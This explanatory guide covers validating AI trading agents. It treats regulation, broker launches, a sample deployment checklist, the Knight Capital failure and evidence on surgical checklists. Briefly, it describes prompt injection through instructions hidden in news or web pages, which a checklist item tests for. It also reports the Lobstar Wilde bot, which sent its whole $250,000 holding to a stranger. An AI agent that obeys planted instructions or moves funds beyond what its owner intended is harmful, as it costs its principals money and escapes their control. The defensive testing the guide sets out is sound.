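# Deployment checklists, starting limits and manual approval for AI trading and payment tools

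## AI trading tools, their validators and the rules that apply

An AI trading tool is software in which an AI model decides or proposes at least part of an order, such as what to buy, when, or how much. Banks and trading firms use such tools, and since the spring of 2026 several US retail brokers have let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. An agent is an AI model that acts through other software over many steps, for example by reading prices, placing an order, checking the result and choosing what to do next. A mistake can cost money before anyone notices it, which is the main reason to have a validator, a person or body other than the tool's builders, check the tool before it trades. The validator may approve the tool, reject it, or recommend or set conditions on its use, such as a cap on the size of its first orders.

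### From the model to the market

Most of these tools run in a loop. Software gathers prices, news and the current state of the account and passes them to a language model as text, along with standing instructions about the strategy. The model outputs a proposed order, which is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of an asset. A market order takes the best price available, while a limit order sets the worst price the sender will accept. Other software converts the proposed order into the format the broker's systems accept, and the broker sends it to an exchange or another trading venue. The model then receives a report of the completed trade, and the loop repeats. The chain of software between the model and the market is called the order path.

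As a running example, suppose a firm has built a language-model agent that trades US shares from a $1,000,000 account and sends up to 100 orders a day. If the agent buys 200 shares at $50, the account has a position (the amount of an asset it holds) of 200 shares. The position's notional, or full market value, is $10,000, which is 1% of the account. A hundred orders of that size would add up to $1,000,000 of trading in a day, even if the agent sold about as much as it bought and ended the day holding very little.

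Errors can occur anywhere along the order path. The model may misread a company's results. The conversion software may treat an intended $5,000 purchase as an order for 5,000 shares, which would cost $250,000 at $50 each. Brokers normally reject orders that an account cannot pay for, but this account can cover the $250,000.

Leverage means holding positions larger than the account's own money, usually with a loan from the broker. If the firm uses its $1,000,000 to hold $2,000,000 of shares, its leverage is two to one, and a 10% fall in those shares costs it $200,000, a fifth of its own money. Liquidation means selling a position for cash. Firms often choose to do this, but a broker that has lent them money can also do it without asking once losses have used up too much of the account's own funds. By then, prices have usually dropped.

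A stop-loss order triggers a sale once the price falls to a chosen level. A stop at $47 is meant to limit the loss on the 200 shares the agent bought at $50 to about $600. But an ordinary stop-loss becomes a market order once triggered, so the shares sell at whatever price is available. If the company announces bad news overnight and the shares open at $40, the loss is about $2,000. Anyone who sets limits on a tool therefore has to consider the notional (the full value of the position, here $10,000) as well as the planned loss.

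Firms automated their trading long before language models existed. A conventional algorithm applies a fixed formula and produces the same order from the same data, whereas a language model may produce different orders. It may also act on text its builders never expected it to read, such as an instruction an attacker has hidden in a web page (a prompt-injection attack). *The Future of Agentic AI*, from a group of UK regulators called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), describes an agentic system as a technical core, an outside environment in which its actions take effect and, where appropriate, an interface through which people set goals and supervise. By this description, a validator who tests only the model has examined only part of the core.

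### How much the tool does alone

An advisory tool suggests trades, and a person decides whether to place them. Other tools prepare a complete order and wait for a person to approve it. An autonomous tool sends orders without a person's approval. The agent in the running example is autonomous, except for any orders the validator holds for a person to approve.

Regulators tend to treat human involvement in AI systems as a sliding scale. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* describes the scale in the Mills Review, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It runs from "operators", who use AI for defined tasks, to "observers", who monitor systems that act continuously within set boundaries. According to the review, financial services is likely to move quickly towards the observer end.

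For now most firms seem to be nearer the operators. A Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October 2026 found that 80% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that only 105 firms answered in full, and that the results describe those firms, not the whole sector.

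Some private investors have gone further. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes Colin Edsman, whose agents scan for promising shares, check open positions before the close and write a weekly report. Dean Ahrens, 19, uses an agent that scores other investors' large options trades and buys in when one meets its criteria. His account grew from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, with one trade returning more than 500%. Such a short record from a single account is very little evidence of how the agent would perform over a year.

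Approval means different things for different tools. At the broker Public, the customer approves each agent once, before it goes live, and the agent can then place orders without further approval. Coinbase Advisor, from the crypto exchange Coinbase, needs the user's approval before any action.

### Who can act as validator

US bank regulators have described what makes this kind of check worth having. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on model risk, the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually cited as SR 26-2, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts at every stage of a model's life. These experts need the knowledge to criticise the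 model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". A reviewer who finds a serious fault but cannot get anyone to act on it therefore does not provide effective challenge.

The regulators think the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function, and they do not require a particular structure. They do warn about conflicts of interest, for instance where the group that develops a model and the group that validates it have different incentives. Internal audit checks whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies, but generally does not repeat the validation.

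Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a bank may have reason to start earlier, such as an urgent business need. In that case the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people who rely on it, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. For the same reason, a tool's starting limit, the cap that applies when it first handles real money, should be lower when less is known about the tool.

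The people who might do this work differ a good deal in what they can refuse.

**A bank's model validation team** usually comes closest to the regulators' description. Its power to block a model comes from the bank's own policies, because SR 26-2 gives validators no legal veto. The team may also have trouble examining a vendor's model, because the bank may never receive the code, the data or the method. The regulators still expect the bank to understand the vendor's design and performance and to keep monitoring the results.

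**A trading firm's risk function** has whatever authority the firm's management gives it. In the running example, the risk function is the validator. It controls the settings that cap the agent's orders, can refuse the launch, and does not report to the head of the trading desk. A risk manager whose bonus depended on the desk's profits would be much less independent.

**A broker that admits outside agents** controls the only route by which the agents' orders reach the market, so it can refuse a connection, cap order sizes or cut an agent off. It usually cannot see the customer's instructions to the model or the model's reasoning. Brokers may not want to act as validators, and several disclaim that role in their terms.

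**An outside tester** may have the most expertise and the fewest ties to the builders, but can only make recommendations unless the contract makes a favourable report a condition of launch. One way to get such testing in the UK is through the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test agentic products.

**The retail customer** becomes the validator when nobody else takes the role. Customers have complete authority over their own money and can leave the account unfunded, set limits where the broker offers them, or disconnect the agent. But most have no means of testing a model that an AI company built and may change. A customer who writes the agent's strategy is also one of its builders, so the agent then has no independent validator.

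### What the rules require

SR 26-2 does not cover the agent in the running example. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The firm is also not a bank, and the regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance does apply to a bank that trades with a conventional statistical model, or with machine learning that is neither generative nor agentic.

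The regulators wrote in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls on tools outside the guidance, such as agents. The guidance replaces guidance from 2011 and sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

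In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk that would consider, in particular, banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request would collect comments from banks and the public. If the agencies decide to issue guidance on agents, it would come later.

For US brokers, the main source is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees them. On 27 January 2026 it published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, in which the FINRA executive Greg Ruppert defines AI agents as systems that can complete tasks without human intervention. *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, lists the dangers that FINRA identified. Agents may act without meaningful human validation or beyond their user's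 authority, and their many-step reasoning can be hard to reconstruct after an incident. They may disclose sensitive data. A general-purpose agent may lack the expertise for complex financial tasks, and a badly chosen objective can lead an agent to results that harm investors or the market.

FINRA attached no new duties to this list. According to FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026), which accompanied the discussion, its rules are technology neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI, so a broker that runs an agent has to supervise it under existing rules. The *GenAI* section of FINRA's annual oversight report suggests that this supervision might include monitoring which systems and data the agent can reach, deciding where a person must be in the loop, tracking the agent's actions and decisions, and building guardrails that restrict its behaviour. FINRA calls these suggestions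 "considerations" and gives no numbers for order sizes or losses.

The EU's older rules for algorithmic trading fall under the directive MiFID II. On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a briefing to help national supervisors apply them consistently. It covers testing, pre-trade controls, governance and outsourcing, and includes a section on AI. The briefing is non-binding, but the MiFID II requirements it addresses are law.

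The UK's FCA set out its expectations on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agentic products. Responsibility for compliance stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it, according to The Paypers, a payments-industry publication. The FCA expects the firm to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the AI risks in their area of the business. They must also provide effective oversight and make sure that problems reach the right people, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

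The FCA's expectations have more force than FINRA's list of considerations, mainly because the FCA ties them to existing duties and names the people accountable for them. Breaches of those duties can lead to fines, public censure, bans on individuals and prosecution. The FCA has not prescribed a deployment checklist or a starting limit, but a UK firm that could produce neither would find it hard to show that it understood its agent's risks and controls.

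The FCA also said firms should work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has authorised it to do, and whether to accept payments it instructs. A company whose product carries out regulated activities, such as giving financial advice or providing payment services, cannot escape regulation by calling itself a technology provider. This may be why the UK version of Meta's Muse agent, launched the same week, lacks the US version's access to bank balances and investment holdings. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the company will connect Muse to UK banking services only after it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs.

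### Retail launches and who bears the loss

US retail brokers began letting AI agents trade before regulators had settled the rules. Robinhood's service, launched on 27 May 2026, shows the usual setup. The customer opens a separate account, funds it, and links an agent such as Anthropic's Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside services. The agent can then read balances, positions and order history, and buy and sell shares by itself, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Customers get a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. But Robinhood warns in its risk disclosure that AI-driven strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so the notifications offer limited reassurance.

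The consumer-finance site Finder compared the public disclosures of five brokers and found that they all leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The launch dates below come from an earlier Finder article on the same products.

| Product | Launch (2026) | Who bears a loss | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Agents | 31 March | Customer, who alone judges whether a strategy is suitable and verifies the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it goes live |
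| Robinhood, Agentic Trading | 27 May | Customer; Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the agent | Separate account, notification of each trade, disconnection at any time |
| Coinbase for Agents | 11 June | Customer, with a warning that outputs may be inaccurate | Separate sub-account; user sets limits on capital, assets and trade size |
| SoFi, Composer | Late June | Customer, who makes the final decision on every trade | Customer sets rules in advance and can test them on past data |
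| Webull, MCP Server | Date not given | Customer, who must verify orders and monitor positions | Connects to the main account; no separate sub-account described |

The safeguards vary much more than the liability terms do. A Coinbase customer can cap the agent's capital and the size of each trade before the agent starts. A Webull customer connects the agent to the main account, so everything in that account is at risk unless the customer finds another way to restrict the agent. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which may help explain an error, but the terms still leave the customer with the loss.

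Account insurance does not cover the loss if an agent buys the wrong share through a solvent broker, because no assets are missing. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage firm fails and customers' assets are missing. It does not cover bad advice or a fall in an investment's value.

An accident outside the brokers' systems shows how quickly such a loss can happen. An OpenAI employee built a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and instructed it in writing to "make no mistakes". That instruction did not limit how much the bot could send. On 22 February 2026, within three days of going live, the bot sent a stranger on X its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account, instead of a small tip.

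The broker Moomoo opened agentic trading to its customers in April. Its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimates that agents could execute some 20% of its volume by the end of 2026, though this is a forecast about his company's own product. Even a fraction of that volume would mean many orders with no validator except the customer.

### The letter to the SEC

Members of Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, about responsibility less than a month after Robinhood's launch. In a letter dated 23 June 2026, the Democratic representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) and colleagues on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) lists eight signatories in all.

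In several of their questions, the members asked whether the SEC had required or recommended conditions that a validator would set: funding limits, position limits, order-size limits, trade approval procedures or transaction logs. They also asked whether it had given any broker or AI developer formal approval or other relief before launch.

Representatives Foster and Sherman also asked about brokers' legal duties to customers, which include supervision, record-keeping and best execution (seeking the most favourable terms for a customer's order). They wanted to know whether those duties shrink when a customer brings an outside agent, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also saw a risk that agents trained on similar data might make the same trades at the same time and deepen a market-wide fall in prices. The letter offers no evidence that this has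 happened. Validation of individual tools would tend to miss this risk, because no single customer or broker could detect it from one account.

The members asked for written answers by 31 July. In late August Finder wrote that nobody had reported a public response from the SEC.

Public statements by the SEC and its officials suggest that the agency will rely on existing law rather than write new rules for agents. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins held up as an example the SEC's handling of electronic trading in the late 1990s, when the agency gave new trading systems room to develop. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that in October the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and added that guidance might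 be "too limited and too late".

The SEC published its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year on 23 October, referring to AI as "Super Intelligence", the term that a recent executive order introduced. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI fits their existing legal duties and whether their controls match what they have told investors. This gives brokers a reason to make sure their advertised safeguards work, but it does not establish what a broker owes a customer whose own agent, connected under terms like Robinhood's, makes a bad trade.

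## What a deployment checklist contains

A deployment checklist sets out the conditions a firm must meet before an AI trading tool handles real money. Each condition has a named owner, who must supply evidence that the firm has met it. No regulator provides a checklist for AI agents, so the validator usually has to write one.

The sample checklist below is for the agent in the running example, which can place at most 100 orders a day. A real checklist would name people instead of job titles. Paper trading, in item 6, means running the agent on live prices with simulated money. The cap in item 11, $10,000 here, depends on how much the firm is willing to lose during the trial.

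| No. | Condition | Evidence | Owner | Does failure stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Purpose and permitted actions** | | | |
| 1 | The firm has written down the agent's strategy, market and account | One-page statement with a signature | Head of trading | Yes |
| 2 | The agent can trade listed US shares and do nothing else | Log of failed attempts to borrow, trade options and withdraw cash | Lead engineer | Yes |
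| | **Data and model version** | | | |
| 3 | Every live server runs the version the firm tested | Version list from each server, with a second engineer's signature | Lead engineer | Yes |
| 4 | No unused trading code remains on live servers | Code inventory | Lead engineer | Yes |
| 5 | Out-of-date prices stop the agent from trading | Log of a blocked order after a tester froze the price feed | Lead engineer | Yes |
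| | **Test results** | | | |
| 6 | The agent stayed within its limits in paper trading | Complete order history, including any breaches | Head of trading | Yes |
| 7 | The agent does not act on instructions hidden in news or web pages | Result for each planted instruction | Risk analyst | Yes |
| 8 | Each known fault has an owner and a repair date | Fault list | Lead engineer | No |
| | **Starting limits** | | | |
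| 9 | Caps exist for order size, position, daily loss and daily orders | Signed calculation | Risk manager | Yes |
| 10 | The live settings match those caps | Line-by-line comparison with the live settings | Risk analyst | Yes |
| | **Automatic controls** | | | |
| 11 | The system rejects any order above $10,000 | Rejection log for a $10,001 order in the live configuration | Risk analyst | Yes |
| 12 | Open orders count towards the position limit | Rejection log for an order that breaks the limit only if open orders fill | Risk analyst | Yes |
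| 13 | The system stops repeated and excess orders | Rejection logs for a duplicate order and for the day's 101st order | Risk analyst | Yes |
| 14 | Neither the agent nor the trading desk can change a limit | Log of failed attempts from both logins | Risk manager | Yes |
| | **Manual approval** | | | |
| 15 | Orders on the approval list wait for a person | Log of a test order that expired without approval | Head of trading | Yes |
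| 16 | An approver is on duty whenever the agent trades | Rota for the first month | Operations manager | No |
| | **Monitoring and kill switch** | | | |
| 17 | Alerts reach someone who must act on them | Response time to a test alert | Operations manager | Yes |
| 18 | The kill switch blocks new orders and cancels open ones | Log of a drill with open orders | Operations manager | Yes |
| 19 | Staff know when to disconnect the agent | Written instructions and drill record | Operations manager | Yes |
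| | **Records** | | | |
| 20 | Software detects any mismatch with the broker's record of positions | Alert after a tester entered a false position | Operations manager | Yes |
| 21 | The log is enough to reconstruct any order | An outsider's reconstruction of ten paper trades | Compliance officer | No |
| | **Responsibility** | | | |
| 22 | One senior manager answers for the agent and can stop it | Signed acceptance | Chief executive | Yes |

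The firm's risk team judges the evidence. It is also responsible for several checklist items, because it sets and tests the limits. A team member who did not run a test should therefore judge its result.

A failure on item 8, 16 or 21 does not stop the launch, because the firm can restrict the agent until the problem is fixed. For example, if the rota has gaps, the firm can let the agent trade only when an approver is at work. But a smaller order size would not make up for a broken kill switch.

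### Writing an item that can fail

A good checklist item states a specific test result that someone can check in the log, such as "The tester sent an order for $10,001 in the live configuration, and the system rejected it." An item such as "Risk controls are adequate" is poor because no particular result would prove it false, so a builder and a risk manager could examine the same system and honestly disagree about it.

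The better item specifies the live system because a test copy may have different settings. It specifies $10,001 because a rejected order for $1,000,000 would show only that there is a cap somewhere below $1,000,000. To reach $10,001 exactly, the tester could try to buy 137 shares at $73. The tester should then read the reason for the rejection, since a different control might have stopped the order. A system that rejected every order would also pass this test, so the tester should send a second order for exactly $10,000, priced a little below the market so that it is unlikely to trade. The tester should confirm that the broker accepts this order, then cancel it.

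General principles also have to be turned into checkable tasks before they can go on a checklist. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 1* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), repeats advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that an agent is not ready if its owner cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. This is sensible, but almost any team could persuade itself that it understands its own agent. Item 21 turns "understand" into a task that an outsider either completes or does not, and items 17 and 18 do the same for "monitor" and "contain".

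The firm should also set the pass mark before the test. If the agent breaks a limit twice during paper trading, item 6 fails, even though the builders will probably have a good explanation for both breaches. They can then correct the fault and run the trial again.

### Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse

Once the evidence is complete, the risk manager approves the agent to start within its starting limits if every item has passed. If the only failed items are ones that do not stop the launch, the risk manager can approve the launch with conditions. If any other item fails, the risk manager refuses and records which items failed and what evidence would change the decision.

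A written condition has to be precise enough for someone who was not at the meeting to enforce it. It should state the fault, the restriction that applies in the meantime, who must correct the fault, what evidence will lift the restriction, and when the condition expires. Suppose item 16 fails because nobody can approve orders in the afternoon. The condition might read:

> The agent may send orders only between 9:30 a.m. and 1 p.m. New York time, because no approver is on duty later. The operations manager must give the risk manager a full rota by 29 January 2027. If the risk manager has not accepted it by the close of trading that day, the agent's permission to trade ends.

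The final sentence of this condition is easy to get wrong. The permission to trade should expire, rather than the restriction, so that the agent stops if nobody does anything. If the restriction ended on 29 January, the agent would gain three extra hours of trading a day because the operations manager had missed a deadline. The risk function should also put the permitted hours into the control settings, where the agent cannot ignore them.

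Expiry dates also help with "governance drift", in which firms widen an agent's limits to avoid interruptions and never tighten them again, or extend the agent to new uses because it seems to work. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment managers, uses the term and gives the example of Two Sigma. In January 2025, the investment firm settled SEC charges for a total of $90 million after a researcher had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. Item 14 offers only partial protection because it stops the trading desk from changing a limit but doesn't prevent changes to the model itself, so the firm also has to repeat the version check in item 3 after launch.

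### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues. The router contained no AI, but it was at the same point in the order path as the software that sends the example agent's orders to its broker.

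The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The last column lists the sample checklist items that would probably have caught each fault.

| When | What happened | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a router function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers | 4 |
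| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not retest the function | 4 |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth. No second person checks. The new code reuses a flag that once switched on Power Peg | 3 |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acts on them | 17 |
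| Market open | Flagged orders reach the eighth server and start Power Peg, which keeps sending child orders because it no longer counts completed shares | 13 |
| Next 45 minutes | Unwanted shares pile up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but the limit does not block new orders | 12 |
| Same period | Staff remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which starts Power Peg on those as well | 18, 19 |

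The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want. It also owed about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it had sold without owning. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

A cap on order size probably would not have helped. The router traded 397 million shares in those 4 million trades, or about 100 shares at a time, and 100 shares of most companies cost less than $10,000. The danger came from the total, so the specimen has separate items for repeated orders and for the position limit.

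According to the SEC, a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the whole event. A kill switch would only have limited the damage, and only if someone had known when to use it. Knight had no procedure for such incidents, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders.

The specimen checklist has the advantage of hindsight, since anyone who writes one today knows about Knight. In 2011, Knight's own reviewers concluded that its controls satisfied the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market. The reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff also disagreed about whether some of the firm's written procedures required evaluating a control or just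 confirming that it existed.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, but the rule required a statement that its controls did comply. The wording was a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. A checklist item worded this way cannot fail, because a firm with very bad controls can still have processes. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

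In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Among other changes, Knight added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. The SEC criticised the response as too narrow because Knight had not considered whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Do checklists work?

Researchers have studied checklists closely in surgery, where they can count deaths and complications over thousands of operations. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The surgical team goes through them aloud in three groups, before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

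*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist. Among 3,733 patients treated before the change, 1.5% died in hospital and 11.0% had complications. Among 3,955 patients treated afterwards, 0.8% died in hospital and 7.0% had complications. Thousands of hospitals then adopted the checklist, and Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it.

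That requirement led to a much larger test. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist with 106,370 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so the study rules out anything close to a halving but not a modest benefit.

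One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted that figure in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Later observations support Leape. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes 51 operations observed at a Canadian teaching hospital. Nurses often ticked all the boxes before the operation had properly begun, and teams rarely held the final debriefing, although the records showed that they had.

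The nurses did this because the hospital wanted every record to be complete, and an empty box could lead to a question from a manager or an error report weeks later. The form allowed "no" as an answer, but most nurses did not think they could use it.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in video of 45 operations in Copenhagen. Teams completed 47% of the items on their hospital's version of the checklist, while the medical records showed 89%. Observers counted an item only if someone spoke it aloud, so staff may have made some of the missing checks silently. Both studies cover single hospitals several years after Ontario's change, so they cannot establish what happened in Ontario in 2010.

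Training may explain some of the difference. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local leader, and the researchers supplied a video, held a teleconference and visited every site. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or special intervention.

The 2009 result may also have overstated the checklist's effect. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, a reply to their critics, that a halving of deaths was more than earlier research had suggested was possible even with perfect care. In a before-and-after study, the checklist's measured effect also includes the effect of anything else that improved in the meantime. The Ontario study has the same weakness, but surgical results tend to improve over time, so this should have made the checklist look better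 there. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. Their death rate was already below the 2009 study's final figure, partly because about 60% of their procedures were day cases.

Other research is just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18, and none of those four studies was in a developed country. One of the stronger studies, a randomised trial in Norway, found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though staff received training along with the checklist. A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, includes a Scottish study in which deaths fell by 36.6% after hospitals adopted the checklist as part of a national safety programme.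 On balance, a checklist probably helps when a trained team carries it out, but does little when an authority just issues it and checks that the boxes are ticked.

These studies can't be used to estimate how many losses a trading firm's checklist will prevent. A surgical team repeats its checklist at every operation, and the check before the incision often takes less than a minute, whereas a validator can spend days on a launch and require a log for each item. Surgeons have also had far longer to learn what goes wrong. A direct test on trading tools would be hard to run. If 1% of launches led to a serious loss and a checklist halved that rate, a study would need about 4,700 launches with the checklist and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

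The findings about false records are more useful to a trading firm, because engineers with a launch date face similar pressure to nurses with a full operating list. The firm should let owners mark an item as failed without penalty, and should not reward anyone for a high completion rate. Owners should attach the evidence before they tick the box. On launch day, the risk manager could also repeat the tests for a few items picked at random.

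### Published checklists

The SEC's market access rule, which dates from 2010, is the closest thing to a compulsory checklist for US share trading. It requires brokers with market access to have controls that block duplicate orders, orders with the wrong price or size, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. In the running example, these duties fall on the broker. The rule covers orders, so a broker can comply without knowing anything about the model that generated them.

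Industry and professional bodies have published voluntary lists. FIA, the main trade association for futures and options markets, published *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), which it says applies to AI as well as older technology. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2* (2026) gives accountants six safeguards for agents of any kind, and its companion article covers the earlier steps. The CFA Institute post is one author's opinion and is mostly about who should make decisions. The table compares what they cover with the groups in the specimen.

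| Group | FIA | ICAEW, both parts | CFA Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted actions | Not covered | Define the task; give the agent as little access as possible | Approve each new use |
| Data and model version | Block orders based on stale or implausible prices; test new software versions | Choose a suitable model; keep a catalogue of prompts | Control changes to the agent's logic |
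| Test results | Exchange's own test script for each new connection | Trial in an isolated copy of the live system | Stress, boundary conditions and rare events |
| Starting limits | Process for setting them, but no amounts | Not covered | Treat limits as decisions for senior committees; no amounts |
| Automatic controls | Detailed, including order size, position, price and repeated trades | Access restrictions only | Mentioned without detail |
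| Manual approval | Only to restart a strategy that has traded repeatedly | Wherever a task needs judgement | Escalation rules |
| Monitoring and kill switch | Detailed | Kill switch outside the model's reasoning | How often the agent nears its limits; no kill switch |
| Records | Comparison with the exchange's record of trades | Decisions that someone can trace and explain | Reasons for changes |
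| Responsibility | Divided among trader, broker and exchange | A named person for each agent | Main subject |

FIA is the most useful of the three for items 11 to 13. It recommends counting open orders towards the position limit, which Knight had failed to do, and having staff independent of trading manage position limits whenever possible. It also recommends blocking any order in an instrument that has no size limit, which is worth adding to the checklist if a firm sets a different cap for each share. FIA's older and broader *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2019) also covers software development, change management, security and documentation.

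The accountants' list covers the agent itself better, and item 22 of the specimen follows its advice to put a named person in charge. But a firm that relied only on the accountants' list could launch an agent with no cap on order size, even if it had a responsible manager and a working kill switch. None of the three publications gives an amount for a first order or position.

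## Limiting what the tool is allowed to do

The validator should decide what kinds of order the agent may send before deciding how large the orders may be, because the kind of order determines how much the firm can lose on it. In the running example, a $10,000 cap on order size would let the agent buy $10,000 of shares with the firm's own money, which could lose the firm at most $10,000, even if the company went bankrupt. The same cap would also let the agent sell $10,000 of shares that it does not own, with no upper limit on the loss.

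The firm should set these permissions at the broker or in code that the agent cannot change. A line in the agent's instructions such as "never borrow money" is less reliable, because the model may misinterpret it or follow other text instead.

### Permissions for a share-trading agent

The agent should have its own account, holding only the money the firm is prepared to put at risk. Suppose the firm keeps $20 million with its broker and moves $1 million into the agent's account. If the agent cannot reach the other $19 million, its mistakes can cost the firm at most $1 million, as long as no permitted trade can lose more than the account holds. A cap on losses should stop the agent well before it loses that much. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a survey of AI agents that trade options, recommends that an agent's account should never draw on the borrowing power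 of its owner's main account. Otherwise, losses could spread to the money the firm meant to protect.

The validator then lists the assets the agent may trade. "Listed US shares" covers thousands of companies, and some trade so rarely that a $10,000 order would move the price. A cautious firm could start with the 500 largest. It should also decide whether to include exchange-traded funds (ETFs), because some are designed to move two or three times as far as an index each day. Buying these would give the agent leverage even if its account cannot borrow.

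Borrowing should be turned off for a first launch. US rules let investors borrow up to half the price of the shares they buy, so an agent with $1,000,000 of the firm's money could otherwise hold $2,000,000 of shares. If those shares fell 60% before the broker could sell them, the firm would lose its $1,000,000 and owe the broker another $200,000.

To sell short, the agent borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return them. If it sells 200 borrowed shares at $50 and the price rises to $150, buying them back costs $30,000, so the firm has lost $20,000 on a $10,000 order, and it could lose more if the price keeps rising. An agent can also go short by accident. Suppose it holds 200 shares, sends an order to sell them, receives no confirmation and sends the order again. If both orders go through, it has sold 200 shares it did not own. An account that does not allow short selling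 should reject the second order, and a tester can check that it does.

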